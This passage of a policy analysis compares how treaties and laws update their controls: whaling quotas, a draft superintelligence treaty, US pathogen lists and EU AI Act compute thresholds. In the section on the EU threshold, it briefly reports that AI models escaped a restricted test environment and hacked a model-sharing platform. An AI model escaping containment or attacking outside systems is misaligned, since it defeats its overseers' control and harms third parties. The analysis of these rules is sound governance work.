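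The three-quarters rule also obstructs conservationists. They have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, and Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that they again fell short of the required majority. At the 2024 meeting in Lima, a resolution on commercial whaling that they supported won by 37 to 12, just over three-quarters, but the sanctuary narrowly failed, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. The rule makes whatever is already in the Schedule hard to change. If a superintelligence annex copied it, the first limits would matter a great deal, because four of 15 members could block any tightening.

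The United Nations drug treaty of 1961 requires a simple majority both to tighten controls and to relax them. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends changes to the treaty's schedules, and the 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on them. In December 2020 they voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, the list for the most dangerous drugs with little medical value. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so governments still had to control it strictly. One switched vote would have defeated the change by producing a tie, and a three-quarters rule would have required 39 votes.

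Simple-majority voting let members act on new medical evidence about cannabis when a minority could otherwise have blocked them. But a majority that depends on one delegation's instructions seems too small for changing a limit meant to prevent an irreversible disaster. Even with simple-majority voting, the system was slow. Cannabis had been in Schedule IV since 1961, and the WHO's experts did not complete a full review of it until 2018.

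### Fifteen members and a worthless proposal

Suppose an expert body has 15 members. Eight votes are enough to tighten a limit, but relaxing it takes twelve. Someone proposes a change with no merit, and the members, who can't tell, vote as if tossing coins. A tightening then passes half the time. The chance of twelve or more votes for a relaxation is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 576 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.018

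where the four numbers on top count the ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 votes.

Suppose the body votes every year on one worthless proposal to halve the limit and one to double it. On average, the limit falls by 0.5 − 0.018 ≈ 0.48 halvings a year. After ten years that is 4.8 halvings, which makes the limit about 28 times stricter even though nobody has learned anything new.

For a computation limit, this drift may not matter much. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the limit has to halve about 1.6 times a year to hold capability constant, and the voting errors account for less than a third of that tightening. A limit on measured capability doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient, so the errors would accumulate.

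Better evidence corrects the drift more than a different voting rule would. The table compares members who guess with members who vote correctly 70% of the time.

| Proposal | Chance that each member votes yes | Passes with 8 votes | Passes with 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, members guess | 50% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Worthless, members usually notice | 30% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Justified, members usually notice | 70% | 95% | 30% |

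With the better-informed members, the drift falls to a twentieth of a halving each year. An annex could help members become better informed by allowing a vote only after the body's staff have reproduced the result behind a proposal. But the last row also shows that a justified relaxation fails 70% of the time under the twelve-vote rule, so its supporters would need more than three attempts on average.

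A minimum size for changes would avoid some pointless votes. The Congressional Research Service applied a proposed minimum energy saving to 26 appliance rules from 2013 to 2017. Fourteen failed, but they accounted for only 8% of the energy saved. A similar minimum would suit AI less well if companies could exploit several small gaps together.

Expiry dates keep mistaken tightenings from accumulating. Suppose each tightening lapses after a year unless eight members vote to renew it. If members are guessing, a worthless tightening lasts two years on average, and one passes every two years on average, so about one is in force at any time. The limit is then roughly twice as strict as it should be, instead of 28 times. But justified tightenings would sometimes lapse too. Even with the better-informed members, one has only a 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% chance of surviving five renewals. A sensible compromise would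 be to let a tightening expire only if it passed with fewer than twelve votes, and to give it several years before the first renewal.

Missing a scheduled review doesn't cancel the limit, which makes such reviews safer but also easier for officials to neglect. In 2021 the Energy Department was late on 33 appliance rulemakings, covering about half of its standards. The International Whaling Commission was supposed to review its Indian Ocean sanctuary in 2002. It says members agreed to keep the sanctuary but did not discuss when to review it again.

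The whaling Schedule's rules for hunting by indigenous communities are a more promising model. These communities' quotas used to expire unless members renewed them, and in 2012 members refused to renew Greenland's. A 2018 amendment lets quotas continue from 2026 for six years at a time if scientists advise that the hunt won't harm the whales, the hunters have kept to the rules and nobody has asked for a change. An annex could renew its limits the same way, with a vote only when the evidence has changed or a member wants a different number.

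### The draft treaty's thirty-day power

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let an official tighten its limits quickly. The Director-General, who would oversee the experts in the Coalition Technical Body, could immediately change a computation limit, the permitted size of an unmonitored chip cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research where "inaction poses a security risk". The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus, which would require both the United States and China to agree.

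Suppose the Director-General learns on 1 March that a new technique makes training ten times as efficient, and cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP that afternoon. Even without objections, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need about a year to make a comparable change. On 31 March the limit returns to 10²⁴ unless both governments have approved the cut. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the other, the cut survives with a probability of

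0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

A laboratory that expected a deadlock could keep its chips and data ready and start training on day 31. If the restriction instead stayed in force until both governments voted to end it, the probability that it would continue would be 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

The cut might not even last the 30 days, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions and the clause on urgent changes does not clearly suspend that power. The drafters' commentary says that rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member".

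For large training runs, a lapse would do less harm than it seems, because Article IV of the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing. If the cut lapsed, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would fall below the ban threshold again, but either government could still stop it. In this range, the draft already makes it much easier to restrict a run than to permit one.

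The lapse would matter more below 10²² FLOP, where developers need no approval. If the Director-General lowered the monitoring threshold to 10²¹ because small runs had become dangerous, and one government withheld its consent, runs between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would go unmonitored again after 30 days. Emergency changes to chip-cluster sizes and research rules have the same weakness.

The clause also allows the Director-General to "change" the limits, which includes raising them. Drafters could fix this flaw by replacing "change" with "lower". A Director-General who feared that a country outside the treaty was getting ahead might raise the computation limit as a security measure. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 chip performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so around 7,700 of them could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP before the change lapsed, and the model would still exist after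 the old limit was restored.

The draft also lets the technical body grant exceptions above the computation limit, for example for medical technology. These stand unless a council member vetoes them. If both governments do nothing, an emergency restriction lapses but an exception stays in force. This seems backwards, since the drafters fear loose limits far more than strict ones.

The emergency power may be so brief for a political reason, since neither government is likely to let an official it doesn't control impose lasting limits on its largest companies. But 30 days is very little time to reproduce a research result and negotiate a response. A temporary listing under the American emergency power over designer drugs now lasts two years, up from one, which gives officials time to complete the ordinary procedure. Letting either government keep the restriction in place for six months might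 allow enough time to gather evidence without handing over permanent control.

### Overreach, evasion and consent

A body that can tighten the definition by a bare majority might keep going until it has banned harmless research. Legislators could prevent this by setting a floor, for instance a tenth of the original computation limit, below which the body needs their permission. But training efficiency triples each year, so a body that lowered the limit only enough to hold capability constant would reach that floor in about two years. Legislators would then have to return to the subject as often as if they had not delegated it. They could instead define the floor by capability, but this would lead to more argument about measurement.

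Governments that can't raise a limit may redefine its terms, as the Energy Department did with showerheads. A department could decide that ten linked training runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP are separate runs, although together they use 9 × 10²⁴. Requiring twelve votes for any change to a definition, test or exemption that would legalise something now forbidden would guard against this, but it would also make routine maintenance difficult, because replacing an outdated test with a better one will often legalise something. The body might allow eight votes for a replacement if its staff first showed that the new test would cover every known dangerous model.

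Losing members' consent is a more serious danger for a treaty. Norway and Russia kept their objections to the whaling moratorium, so it does not bind them. Iceland rejoined the convention in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and 18 governments objected to that reservation. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The moratorium still protects many whales because few countries want to hunt them, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive the departure of one major AI power. Separate majorities like those in the Montreal Protocol would reduce the risk that one group of countries imposes limits on another, but under any voting rule, a government could still leave if it believed it would be safer outside.

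Critics could also say that such a system makes the ban impossible to lift. Relaxing the annex would leave the general prohibition in place, but legislators or treaty members should still decide early what would persuade them to lift it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Somebody would have to judge whether that condition had been met, and under a consensus rule either power could reject the judgment. In 1982 the whaling commission promised a scientific assessment without agreeing what finding would end the moratorium, and its members are still arguing about it.

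## US lists of dangerous pathogens and restricted research

US agencies define dangerous biology in two ways. The select agent list names organisms and toxins, and people who keep one without registering can go to prison. Separate research policies describe kinds of experiments, such as making a virus spread more easily, that the government reviews or refuses to fund. Since 2012 these policies have relied less on named organisms and more on what an experiment might produce. They now cover dangerous work that the older lists missed, but researchers find it harder to tell whether a project is allowed. A superintelligence ban that also forbids research towards superintelligence would have to choose between listing specific kinds of work and describing what the work might produce.

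### The select agent list

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law stopped him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list agents that could severely threaten public health. Morse, who helped lead the committee that designed the scheme, writes in *Pathogen Security* (2015) that the criteria are how an infection affects people, how contagious the agent is and by what routes, and whether vaccines or treatments work.

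At first the rules covered only shipments. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI asked which laboratories held the bacterium, and officials could name only those that had sent or received it since 1997. Congress then passed two laws. The 2001 law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess any biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, this offence doesn't depend on a list. The 2002 law required everyone who holds a listed agent to register, and knowingly holding one without registration carries up to five years in prison. It also gave the agriculture department its own list of agents that threaten animals and plants.

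Both departments must review their lists at least every two years. Government scientists advise them, the public can comment on proposals, and the departments decide. The list had 42 entries in 1997 and 65 by 2015, and it now has about 63.

The link between the crime and the list has failed at least once. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against William Gibbs, whom prosecutors had accused of possessing ricin without registration. The criminal statute referred to numbered sections of the health department's regulations, but the department had since renumbered them, and ricin was now in a section the statute didn't mention. Congress fixed the reference the following year. A superintelligence statute could avoid this problem by referring to its annex by name, "as amended", instead of by section number.

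### One addition and five removals

On 17 November 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which manages the health department's list, added hybrid viruses made by giving SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind Covid-19, genes that help the original SARS virus cause disease. The rule took effect the day it was published, and CDC invited comments afterwards (CDC, 2021). Laboratories had 30 days to report any such viruses and 90 days to register them. CDC recorded three public comments and no requests to register the viruses (CDC, 2022). The final rule came 471 days after the interim one, on 3 March 2023, and adopted it "without change", according to Ballotpedia's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins rule (2023)*.

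Removing agents from the list took much longer. On 30 January 2024 the health department published its proposal, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The final rules came on 17 December and took effect on 16 January 2025, 352 days after the proposal. Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the removal of five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, and the others were a horse virus and a maize pathogen. The agriculture department's inspection service, which called the old controls "regulatory barriers", expected the change to speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests (APHIS, 2024).

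CDC's docket for these removals carries a 2020 number, so the review probably took more than four years. The agriculture department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that this met the requirement for a review every two years because officials had started it within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, the law sets no deadline for finishing a review. ControlAI's six-monthly review of precautions could be read the same way unless the bill also set a date for publishing the result.

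The two cases show that an agency doesn't need a special voting rule to tighten a list faster than it relaxes one. American agencies may skip advance public comment when they have good cause, and a severe threat to public health is a better reason for haste than the convenience of *Brucella* researchers. But restricting the hybrid viruses was easy because no laboratory seems to have been working with them. An emergency cut to a computation limit would probably affect companies that had already bought the chips.

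### From organisms to experiments

Listing an organism restricts who may hold it, but a registered scientist can still make it more dangerous. Before 2001, according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, most proposals for preventing misuse focused on physical access to pathogens. Attention later turned to the knowledge that research produces. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 was already a select agent, but the list gave American officials little say over such experiments. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, told the Federation of American Scientists that the select agent rule identified only two categories of experiment for possible restriction. He wanted the government to add more, including work that creates new potential pandemic pathogens.

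The 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (research whose results others could misuse) covered projects that involved one of 15 named agents and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Officials reviewed each project and agreed a plan to reduce the risk. The original SARS virus wasn't among the 15, so an experiment to make it more contagious fell outside the policy.

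Listing organisms by name also works less well as genetic engineering improves. A laboratory can move a dangerous trait into an unlisted organism or build one that has no name. The 2021 entry on hybrid viruses partly solves this by describing how scientists would make them, but it covers only one combination of two viruses. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of SARS‑CoV/SARS‑CoV-2 Chimeric Viruses* requires approval before anyone makes these hybrids.

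In 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It covered many more pathogens and created a stricter category for work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It also left more to local judgement. At the University of Utah, for example, a committee would decide how much containment was needed for an organism with no official risk rating, which would determine whether the policy applied.

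| | Organisms | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents | Seven effects | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| 2024 policy | Select agents and other high-risk pathogens | Wider set of effects; enhanced pandemic potential | Review by the institution, and by the funding department for the riskiest work |
| NIH's 2025 interim rule | Any infectious agent or toxin | Making it more harmful or transmissible | Funding suspended, or ended for some foreign projects |
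| 2026 policy | Any harmful organism or toxin | Seven effects, if the harm to society could be serious | Funding banned |

### Fourteen months between policies

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. Universities had already prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

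The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, stopped funding some research before the new definition was settled. It adopted an interim definition that covered enhancing an agent's "pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", as the University of Maine told its researchers. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and officials also halted some antibody studies.

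The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and took 441 days instead of 120. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The seven effects are nearly the same as in 2012. The main changes are that the policy drops the 15 names and that the government now refuses to fund the research instead of only reviewing it.

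Researchers are still waiting for detailed guidance. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it (until 17 November 2026), and another gives them 180 (until 16 January 2027). In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all potentially dangerous projects as on hold until the agency set its own requirements. NIH is also replacing its general laboratory safety guidelines, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards.

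### A tuberculosis experiment under both approaches

Suppose a researcher wants to give tuberculosis bacteria a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. This is a common laboratory technique that lets her use the drug to kill every bacterium that hasn't taken up her other changes. The 2012 policy would not apply to her experiment, because tuberculosis is not among the 15 agents it lists.

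Under the 2026 policy, she has to consider whether kanamycin is a "clinically useful" treatment. The World Health Organization no longer recommends it for tuberculosis, but some doctors might still want it available. She must also judge whether the experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The government won't fund the work if there is a "substantial risk" of producing the resistant strain, which is her aim, and the consequences could be that serious. If the project only "could potentially" produce it, she needs a review. The policy explains potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, but gives no figure.

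She must answer in writing. If she wrongly declares that the rules don't apply, she and her university may lose federal life science funding for up to five years. A new review body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. If she reports a possible problem, a university committee of at least five people helps her write a risk assessment. The review body then has a 90-day target for advising the funding agency, which makes the decision. The possible penalty and the review might well lead a cautious researcher to choose another organism.

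The review body is independent of individual funding agencies, but its members will include government officials, and it can only make recommendations. It applies the definition to one project at a time and cannot revise it. The White House science office revises the definition at least every four years.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules worry about the new policy's vague wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function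 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

One clear advantage of the broad wording is that it can cover things nobody has made yet. For example, the policy covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural life. Some scientists fear that existing organisms would have no defence against them. But the drafters named mirror organisms in a footnote, presumably because they weren't sure the general wording would clearly cover them. A superintelligence annex could likewise add named examples to a broad category.

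### What the list did to research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of the select agent rules. It compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Both regulated fields grew, with more researchers publishing and more organisations working together, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But researchers left the regulated fields faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and each paper cost much more.

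| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If *Klebsiella* shows how much costs would have risen anyway, the extra increase was a little under fourfold for anthrax and about 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the anthrax letters brought a lot of money into the field, some of it for work that produces few papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The findings on foreign collaboration are also hard to attribute to the list. Joint papers with foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, and they declined in anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria, where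 the rules should have mattered least.

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* emphasised the fall in anthrax papers per dollar, but the growth in both fields matters just as much. Governments can apparently restrict a field and still expand it if they fund it well enough. A superintelligence ban is unlikely to bring a comparable increase in funding for the research it restricts.

Surveys show how scientists experienced the rules. Morse reports that in 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers felt the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. In another survey, of 198 scientists, nearly two-thirds were moderately or highly stressed about unwittingly breaking a rule, even though the rules named the organisms they covered, according to Social Science Space. Only 16% were similarly stressed about injury or death,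 though they worked with some of the world's deadliest pathogens. Still, 93% of the investigators in a survey that Morse cites thought the agents should be regulated.

Safety rules don't always slow research. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* examines the University of California, which tightened its rules after a research assistant died in 2008. Compared with laboratories that did only theory or computing, those that handled chemicals or biological materials published at about the same rate as before. The laboratories that had most often used dangerous compounds cut back on flammable and unfamiliar hazardous substances without changing their overall research agenda. But researchers who study anthrax can't switch to a safer material the way chemists often can.

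The benefits are harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules. Many listed organisms also live in nature, where someone with modest training could collect them. Casadevall and Relman argue in *Microbial threat lists* that lists of organisms may make society more vulnerable to biological attack, because they can hinder work on defences.

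### Lists of forbidden AI research

*Catching bugs*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, draws lessons for AI from the select agent programme. It points out that risks in both fields are hard to forecast and that some arise during research, before anyone releases a product. But an AI technique is harder to identify than a listed bacterium, because an inspector can check the bacterium's genome, while an annex can only describe the technique in words.

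Suppose an annex bans training a small model to copy a larger model's answers, because this spreads dangerous abilities cheaply. A laboratory could instead have the large model grade the small model's own answers, then train the small model on those grades. The small model might gain much of the same ability without copying anything. The expert body could add this method to the annex, but by then the laboratory would already have the model.

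A functional entry, such as a ban on all research that makes training more efficient, would close that gap, but it would also cover a student who finds a better way to clean training data. The drafters could limit the entry to research with potentially serious consequences, as the 2026 pathogen policy does. Nearly every dispute would then be about whether the consequences are serious enough, and experts disagree about that far more than about whether a method saves computation.

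An annex could follow the 2012 policy in combining a list with a set of effects, and restrict efficiency research only on models above a certain size. This seems a good compromise in that students with small models would know the restriction didn't apply to them, but it would also let developers work out their methods on small models and then use them on large ones. Published exemptions would probably help more. The select agent programme lets laboratories apply to have weakened strains excluded, and it publishes the exclusions, so one laboratory's answer is useful to all the others. An AI expert body could publish its rulings on particular methods in the same way, although it would have to leave out details that help people build the banned system.

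The choice should also depend on how severe the penalty is. Under the 2026 policy, researchers mainly risk losing their funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would need legislation. American biosecurity law imposes prison terms for possessing a listed agent or for having no peaceful purpose. ControlAI's draft would punish the pursuit of a research goal, such as automated AI research, with up to life in prison, so its definition of that goal needs to be much clearer than anything in the pathogen policy.

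Legislators also have to decide where to put the definition. The select agent list is in regulations made under a statute. To remove *Brucella*, the departments had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. The definitions of dangerous experiments have been in executive policy, which a president can order officials to rewrite without asking Congress or the public. If a US ban on superintelligence left its list of forbidden research in such a policy, a president who opposed the ban could suspend the list on the first day in office, and laboratories could start the work before Congress responded.

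## Compute thresholds in AI laws now in force

Under the AI laws now in force, a company whose model crosses a compute threshold may have to notify a regulator, assess risks or report accidents, but it can still build and sell the model. The European Union's AI Act offers the best evidence on updating, because it sets a threshold and instructs the European Commission to keep it current. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and three years later it has not changed, although experts, governments and companies have all asked for a revision.

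### How the EU threshold works

The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, if they have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. A company that ignores these duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

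*CHAPTER V*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that this duty can arise before training ends, because companies plan large runs and allocate computing power in advance. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties still apply.

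The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, benchmark results, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach. The Commission presumes a high market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

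The Commission can start a designation itself or in response to a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which has up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel cannot designate a model or change the 10²⁵ figure, but it can ask the Commission to act on a particular model. The chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, by contrast, had to rely on a government to submit a proposal.

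Only the Commission can start a change to the compute threshold, which it "shall" amend by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council can then object. The Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. Article 51 sets no date for either change, but the Act requires a yearly review of its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses.

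The threshold also misses models that a company uses only for research and development before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes them. A ban on developing superintelligence would have to cover such models from the first day of training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the New York Times' assessment that this was a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

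### Attempts to revise the number

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, ideally before the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. It argued that the lower threshold covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It also proposed a capability test as an "optional alternative" to measuring compute. If developers could choose between the two, each could pick whichever kept its model out of the stricter class.

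France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who campaigns on safety, supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. The Commission promised to brief national governments on its plans on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

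The Commission had technical advice from a pool of experts that its research centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six reports on classifying models (European Commission, 2025). One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), came out in October, about three weeks after the date of the promised briefing. Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The report carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

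In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

That summer, legislators amended the AI Act itself through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. They did not change Article 51 or Annex XIII, and although they restated the article on delegated acts, they left the Commission's power over the threshold unchanged. The Act's threshold was still 10²⁵ in September. A change adopted after that is very unlikely to have taken effect by early December, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object.

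The Commission has a power designed to let it update the threshold without amending the statute, but it has left that power unused for longer than it took to amend the statute. The Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026. By 5 December 2026, 443 days after the date of the promised briefing on the threshold, the threshold had not changed.

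A deadline probably explains much of the difference. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Governments and Parliament had to act by then or let the rules apply. The Commission has no such deadline for changing the 10²⁵ threshold.

The Commission has also changed a different threshold, the amount of compute treated as a sign that a model is general-purpose. In April 2025 it consulted on guidelines that would have set this at 10²² FLOP, and the final guidelines, published that July, set it at 10²³. The Commission moved quickly because guidelines are not binding and need no objection period, and because it wanted them published before the rules applied in August.

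### Models above the line and people to check them

Nobody outside the Commission knows exactly how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, with allowances for trade secrets, but none appears to be public yet. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. It looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed the threshold, then investigates how they were trained. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens more would probably exceed it in the coming months. The total is therefore probably above 50 by now.

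The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July, according to Stan. The New York Times put the office's safety unit at about 40 by late September. That is fewer than one person per model, although one company often makes several models that share much of their paperwork.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model individually by December 2026, so those providers could all have entered the stricter class by crossing the threshold.

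### Two meanings of an up-to-date threshold

France, Germany and the industry paper all supported raising the threshold, but the case for lowering it is at least as easy to make. Article 51 tells the Commission to take account of both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers train increasingly capable models without reaching it. Better hardware lets developers train larger models, so the threshold has to rise if it is meant to cover only the most advanced ones.

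The gap between the two readings grows quickly. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as were above 10²⁵ in June 2025. To keep the number of covered models steady, the Commission would therefore have to raise the line tenfold in about a year and a half, or some 4.5 times a year. To keep the covered level of capability steady, at the threefold yearly efficiency gain assumed earlier, it would have to divide the line by 3 annually. After two years the results would be

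10²⁵ × 4.5² ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

which are about 180 times apart. Technical experts could agree on every figure in that calculation and still not know which threshold the law requires.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which tends to favor raising the compute threshold as those models improve. This suits a law that focuses a small staff on a few leading companies. A ban on superintelligence has a different purpose, so its statute would have to require the expert body to tie the threshold to a fixed level of danger, whatever the leading companies are doing.

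The same proposal would also have given the industry only temporary relief. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ that summer, it would have covered very few models at first. By January 2027, about as many models would have exceeded the new threshold as had exceeded the old one in summer 2025, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030.

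### What training computation leaves out

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the main case for counting training computation. They argued that it correlates with capabilities and risks, that a company can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They concluded that it was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Even the industry paper calls computation the most practical proxy for now, though it favors direct tests of capability in the long run.

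The correlation has since weakened, partly because developers now use much more computation after training. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses two operations per parameter for each token it produces. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need about

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 500 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

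for a short answer of 500 tokens. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens and makes 100 separate attempts, it uses 10,000 times as much and may solve problems that it would otherwise fail. Its training total stays at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU line, however long it thinks. This kind of use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

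Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes, can greatly improve an existing model's skills with a fraction of the original computation. DeepSeek used it to turn a general language model into R1, which was close to the best reasoning models when it came out in January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half the EU threshold.

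Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's answers, depends heavily on the counting rules. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them:

Writing the solutions: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ FLOP
Training the small model: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

The preamble to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, so the total is about 2.2 × 10²³, leaving out the large model's own training. The industry paper proposed that the Commission stop counting synthetic data, partly because developers cannot easily tell which of it ends up in the final model. That would cut the total to about a twelfth, 1.8 × 10²². Neither total comes near 10²⁵, but changing what counts can evidently matter as much as changing the threshold. An expert body would need control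 over both, especially as a change in what counts may attract much less attention.

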